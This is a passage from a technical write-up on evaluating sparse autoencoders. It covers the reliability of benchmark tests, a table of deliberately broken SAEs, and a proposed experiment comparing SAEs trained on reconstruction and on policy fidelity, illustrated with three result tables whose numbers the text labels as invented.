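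Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds and recommend comparing SAEs at several sparsity levels, with L0 between 20 and 200. Many scores vary with sparsity, so a comparison at one level can mislead. They also advise against combining the test scores into a single number, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

Their evidence supports the view that a good sparsity-fidelity curve isn't sufficient. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries so that the first part can reconstruct activations on its own. They ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered at low L0, but did best on five of the eight tests over the usual range of sparsity. "Necessary" therefore makes more sense as a minimum standard. It can't mean that better features always come with higher fidelity if the SAE with the fifth-best fidelity can have the best features. An SAE that destroys the model's behaviour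 isn't a good account of it, but beyond some point more fidelity needn't mean better features.

### Which tests can rank SAEs?

An independent test is of little use if it can't rank SAEs reliably. Chanin audited six of the tests, including sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 labelled datasets instead of five. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation did badly, and they account for two of the Matryoshka SAEs' five wins.

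Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For sae-probes with one feature, the scores of two single runs had to differ by more than 0.004 for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for the original sparse probing with one feature. For targeted probe perturbation with ten deleted features, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.039, which is larger than the score (0.025).

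When Chen and colleagues adapted a model to its SAE, the one-feature sparse probing score rose by 0.028. By these thresholds, that rise could be noise, though this is only a rough check because the thresholds vary between SAEs. Karvonen's mixed results after fine-tuning relied partly on the two deletion tests, so some of that disagreement may come from the tests themselves.

The audit also checked whether scores distinguish between SAEs at different stages of training. SAEs with more training scored lower on both deletion tests when the tests deleted 500 features. Chanin then trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the versions. Four of the seven were basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of features in use. The other three were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five, and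 RAVEL's "disentangle" score. The tests ranked very different SAEs in broadly similar orders (an average rank correlation of 0.44), but their rankings of similar SAEs were almost unrelated (0.08).

To check whether the evaluations agree with the truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their test scores with how well they had recovered the true directions. Sparse probing scores correlated reasonably well with recovery (0.48 to 0.87) for concepts involving features that the SAE could be expected to learn. Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with recovery at the test's standard setting. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 when the test deleted ten features and −0.64 when it deleted 500. Even with ten deleted, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The synthetic data has no language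 or model to edit, so this check couldn't cover interpretability or RAVEL.

A simpler check used deliberately broken SAEs. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the features, and another had random weights and the same L0 as the original:

| | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
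| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, "disentangle" | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, ten features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the reconstruction, but the top three scores don't change because they don't use the decoder. They therefore can't show whether policy training has found better directions. The random SAE also scores about 0.74 on both probing tests, so a score of 0.80 is only about 0.06 higher than the random SAE's.

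Chanin recommends avoiding the two deletion tests and finds sae-probes the most reliable of the six, though it also has difficulty telling similar SAEs apart. RAVEL's "disentangle" score complements sae-probes well because it depends on the decoder and has little noise. The audit is limited, since its comparisons of real SAEs during training all used one language model and it used only three seeds.

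Policy fidelity scores were reliable. Among the four very different SAEs, the spread in KL scores was about ten times the noise between checkpoints, compared with five to seven times for sae-probes and 1.8 times for interpretability. This is a problem for our question because the most precise scores are the ones researchers can train on directly. The independent tests are noisier, so they need more seeds to detect a difference of the same practical importance.

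### A cross-scoring design

No published study seems to have made the full comparison, so this design is a proposal. It needs an agent with a policy and a value head, in a game where a program can label the relevant facts in each state. Researchers would train four kinds of SAE at the same layer:

- one on reconstruction
- one on KL divergence from the original policy
- one on a mixture of the two
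- a weak SAE, trained on the same KL loss but with random encoder weights that never change

The weak SAE shows how much the policy loss can raise each score when the SAE can't learn what its features detect. If it does well on a feature test, a high score on that test is only weak evidence that an SAE's features are better.

All four should have the same dictionary size and use TopK with the same $k$, so that L0 matches and no L1 penalty can favour one of them. The comparison should cover several values of $k$. Each kind should get the same number of learning-rate tuning runs, since settings chosen for one objective may not suit another. Because KL training uses more compute per step, researchers should report one comparison at equal data and another at equal compute. Every SAE should be trained on the data in the same order.

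Each SAE then gets every score, whatever its training objective:

- KL, reconstruction and value error on new states
- KL and task success over whole episodes, including new tasks or opponents
- detection of labelled facts, with raw coordinates as a baseline
- edits to one fact that should leave others alone, with supervised features as the standard

The labelled facts should include some that don't affect the current move, such as a door colour that matters only later. Training on policy fidelity may improve the features for facts that affect the current move but lose the features for other facts, and an average over both kinds of fact would hide this.

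Five seeds per kind of SAE would be a reasonable minimum. With five, a difference between two averages is statistically significant at the usual 95% level if it exceeds about 1.5 times the standard deviation across seeds. Researchers should choose the main feature tests before training, because with enough scores, each SAE will beat the other on at least one by chance.

### Three possible results

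The numbers below are invented. "Facts" is an F1 score for detecting labelled facts. "Edits" is the success of edits as a share of the success achieved with supervised features. Higher is better for every measure except KL, where lower is better.

In the first result, policy training has only improved its own objective:

| Trained on | KL | Activation variance explained | Value variance explained | Facts | Edits |
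|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Policy | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Mixture | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Policy, weak SAE | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| *Smallest reliable difference* | *0.01* | *0.02* | *0.03* | *0.03* | *0.05* |

The policy-trained SAE has by far the lowest KL, but it ties with the reconstruction-trained one on facts and edits and does worse on value. The weak SAE gets two-thirds of the improvement in KL even though its features are poor. Its low scores on facts and edits also show that those tests can detect bad features, so the tie is informative. Policy training or the mixture is still the better choice for anyone who needs a faithful stand-in for the agent.

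In the second result, the features are better:

| Trained on | KL | Activation variance explained | Value variance explained | Facts | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Policy | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Mixture | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Policy, weak SAE | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| *Smallest reliable difference* | *0.01* | *0.02* | *0.03* | *0.03* | *0.05* |

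The policy-trained and weak SAEs have the same KL scores as before, so KL alone couldn't distinguish this result from the earlier one. The policy-trained SAE now leads on value, facts and edits, none of which were in its loss, and each lead is larger than the noise. The weak SAE was trained with the same loss but doesn't show these gains. The policy-trained SAE explains less activation variance, but this doesn't count against it because it was never trained to explain that variance. The conclusion would apply only to this agent and these facts, and other agents would need their own tests.

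The third result is undecided:

| Trained on | KL | Activation variance explained | Value variance explained | Facts | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Policy | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Mixture | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Policy, weak SAE | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| *Smallest reliable difference* | *0.01* | *0.02* | *0.03* | *0.06* | *0.09* |

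Policy training is ahead on facts and behind on edits, but neither difference is reliable. This is weaker evidence of a tie than the first result, where the tests clearly separated the weak SAE from the others. Here, the weak SAE scores within the noise of the fully trained ones on both feature tests, so the features may be equally good, or the tests may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference. With 20 seeds per kind instead of five, the threshold for a reliable difference on facts would fall from 0.06 to a little under 0.03, and a true lead of 0.04 would probably be detectable. If the weak SAE still scored almost as well as the others, the researchers would need a harder test.
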